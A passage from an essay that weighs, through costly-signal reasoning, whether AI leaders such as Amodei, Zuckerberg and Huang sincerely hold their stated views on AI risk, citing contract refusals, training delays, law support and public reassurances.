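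Suppose a sincere leader has a 50 per cent chance of turning down a valuable contract on principle, and an insincere one has a 10 per cent chance of turning it down. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that a leader is sincere should become 83 per cent confident if the leader turns the contract down. But if an insincere leader fears that staff will resign over the contract, and so has a 40 per cent chance of refusing it, confidence should rise to only 56 per cent. A costly act is weaker evidence of belief when it also solves another problem for the company.

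| Act | Cost to the company | Can outsiders check the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the extinction statement or speaking at the UN | Almost none | Yes |
| Signing the White House accord | Little, because it is voluntary | Partly |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Little | Partly |
| Anthropic's support for SB 53 | Small, because it already did much of what the law required | Yes |
| OpenAI's pauses in training | Some, though the August pause covered only part of its work | Hardly |
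| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Probably large | No, because nobody outside knew the schedule |
| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms | Large at the time | Mostly |

Supporting a law is usually much cheaper than obeying it. If a law would cost a company $2 billion, and the company's support raises the chance that it passes from 20 to 22 per cent, the expected cost of that support is $40 million. Amodei's November proposals are therefore only modest evidence of sincerity until Congress seems likely to pass them. If Anthropic still supports them then, that will be stronger evidence.

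Refusing the Pentagon is the best evidence on the list, because the government reacted publicly and Anthropic could not have known how far the dispute would go. The refusal may also have helped Anthropic keep staff and win customers, so it doesn't prove that Amodei believes everything he says about catastrophe. And because it concerned weapons and surveillance, it is weak evidence that he fears rogue AI. The training delay is more relevant to that fear but much harder to check. Amodei says Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead, and a dated list with amounts would make this claim more persuasive.

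The sacrifices a leader declines to make are also evidence of how worried they are. Karpf argues that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic could answer that it needed the money to stay at the frontier, where it believes it can influence other labs. But the same argument could justify almost any profitable decision, so it isn't evidence that the company puts safety first.

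Some employees made larger personal sacrifices than their leaders. According to Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although this might have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Their choices are strong evidence that some people inside the labs are afraid, but don't show that the people who stayed are insincere. Someone equally afraid might think it better to work on safety from within.

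Warnings can also hurt the companies that make them. Critics blamed Amodei's warnings for the June order that led Anthropic to switch off two models. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* argues that AI founders spent years telling people their products might replace them or worse, and now seem baffled that people believed them. Alexander thinks a corporate plot based on such warnings would be "incredibly dumb". That seems a little strong, because a strategy can help a company raise money for years before it turns the public against the company. But the warnings make less sense as advertising as they attract more hostility.

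### The leaders who reassure

Critics who look for motives behind warnings should also look for them behind reassurance, which can likewise be sincere or profitable. Mark Zuckerberg has mostly been consistent. He tried to calm Musk about AI in 2014, dismissed fear of a takeover in 2016 and did not sign the extinction statement in 2023. His record fits sincere belief about as well as Amodei's early warnings do. But he was already worried about lawmakers in 2014, so he has had a business reason to reassure people throughout that period.

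By July 2025 Zuckerberg accepted that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, though his remedy was still Meta's own product. At the White House in September 2026 he said that companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed that the public must be confident that the technology works as intended. The accord was voluntary, and supporting it required little of Meta. Audits can give the public good reason for confidence, but a company that mainly wants people to feel safe will be tempted to choose easy audits.

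Jensen Huang of Nvidia has an even clearer interest in reassuring the public, because AI companies buy more chips when they build faster. Lovely reports that Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. In a 2023 magazine profile, Huang compared AI to a microwave oven, said it only processed data, and said he had never worried about it. In September 2026 he objected to a slowdown, and he has defended the open models that Amodei's proposals would make harder to build. These positions suit Nvidia, but he may also believe them.

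According to the same profile, Huang also thought that no AI should be able to learn "without a human in the loop", a view that could hurt his business. A law that enforced this strictly would restrict the automated AI research that the leading labs had begun by 2026, and probably reduce their demand for chips. If Huang campaigned for such a law, that would be much better evidence that he took the danger seriously than the remark itself.

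Leaders who are confident that AI will not cause a catastrophe could also take a different kind of costly step, by offering to accept full legal responsibility if it does. The offer would cost little if they were right. Neither Zuckerberg nor Huang appears to have made one, and Meta criticised SB 1047, which would have let California sue developers that failed to take reasonable care. This isn't strong evidence that either man privately doubts what he says, because any company's lawyers would advise against such an offer. But their public confidence has not yet cost their companies anything, so it deserves about as much weight as a signature on the extinction statement.
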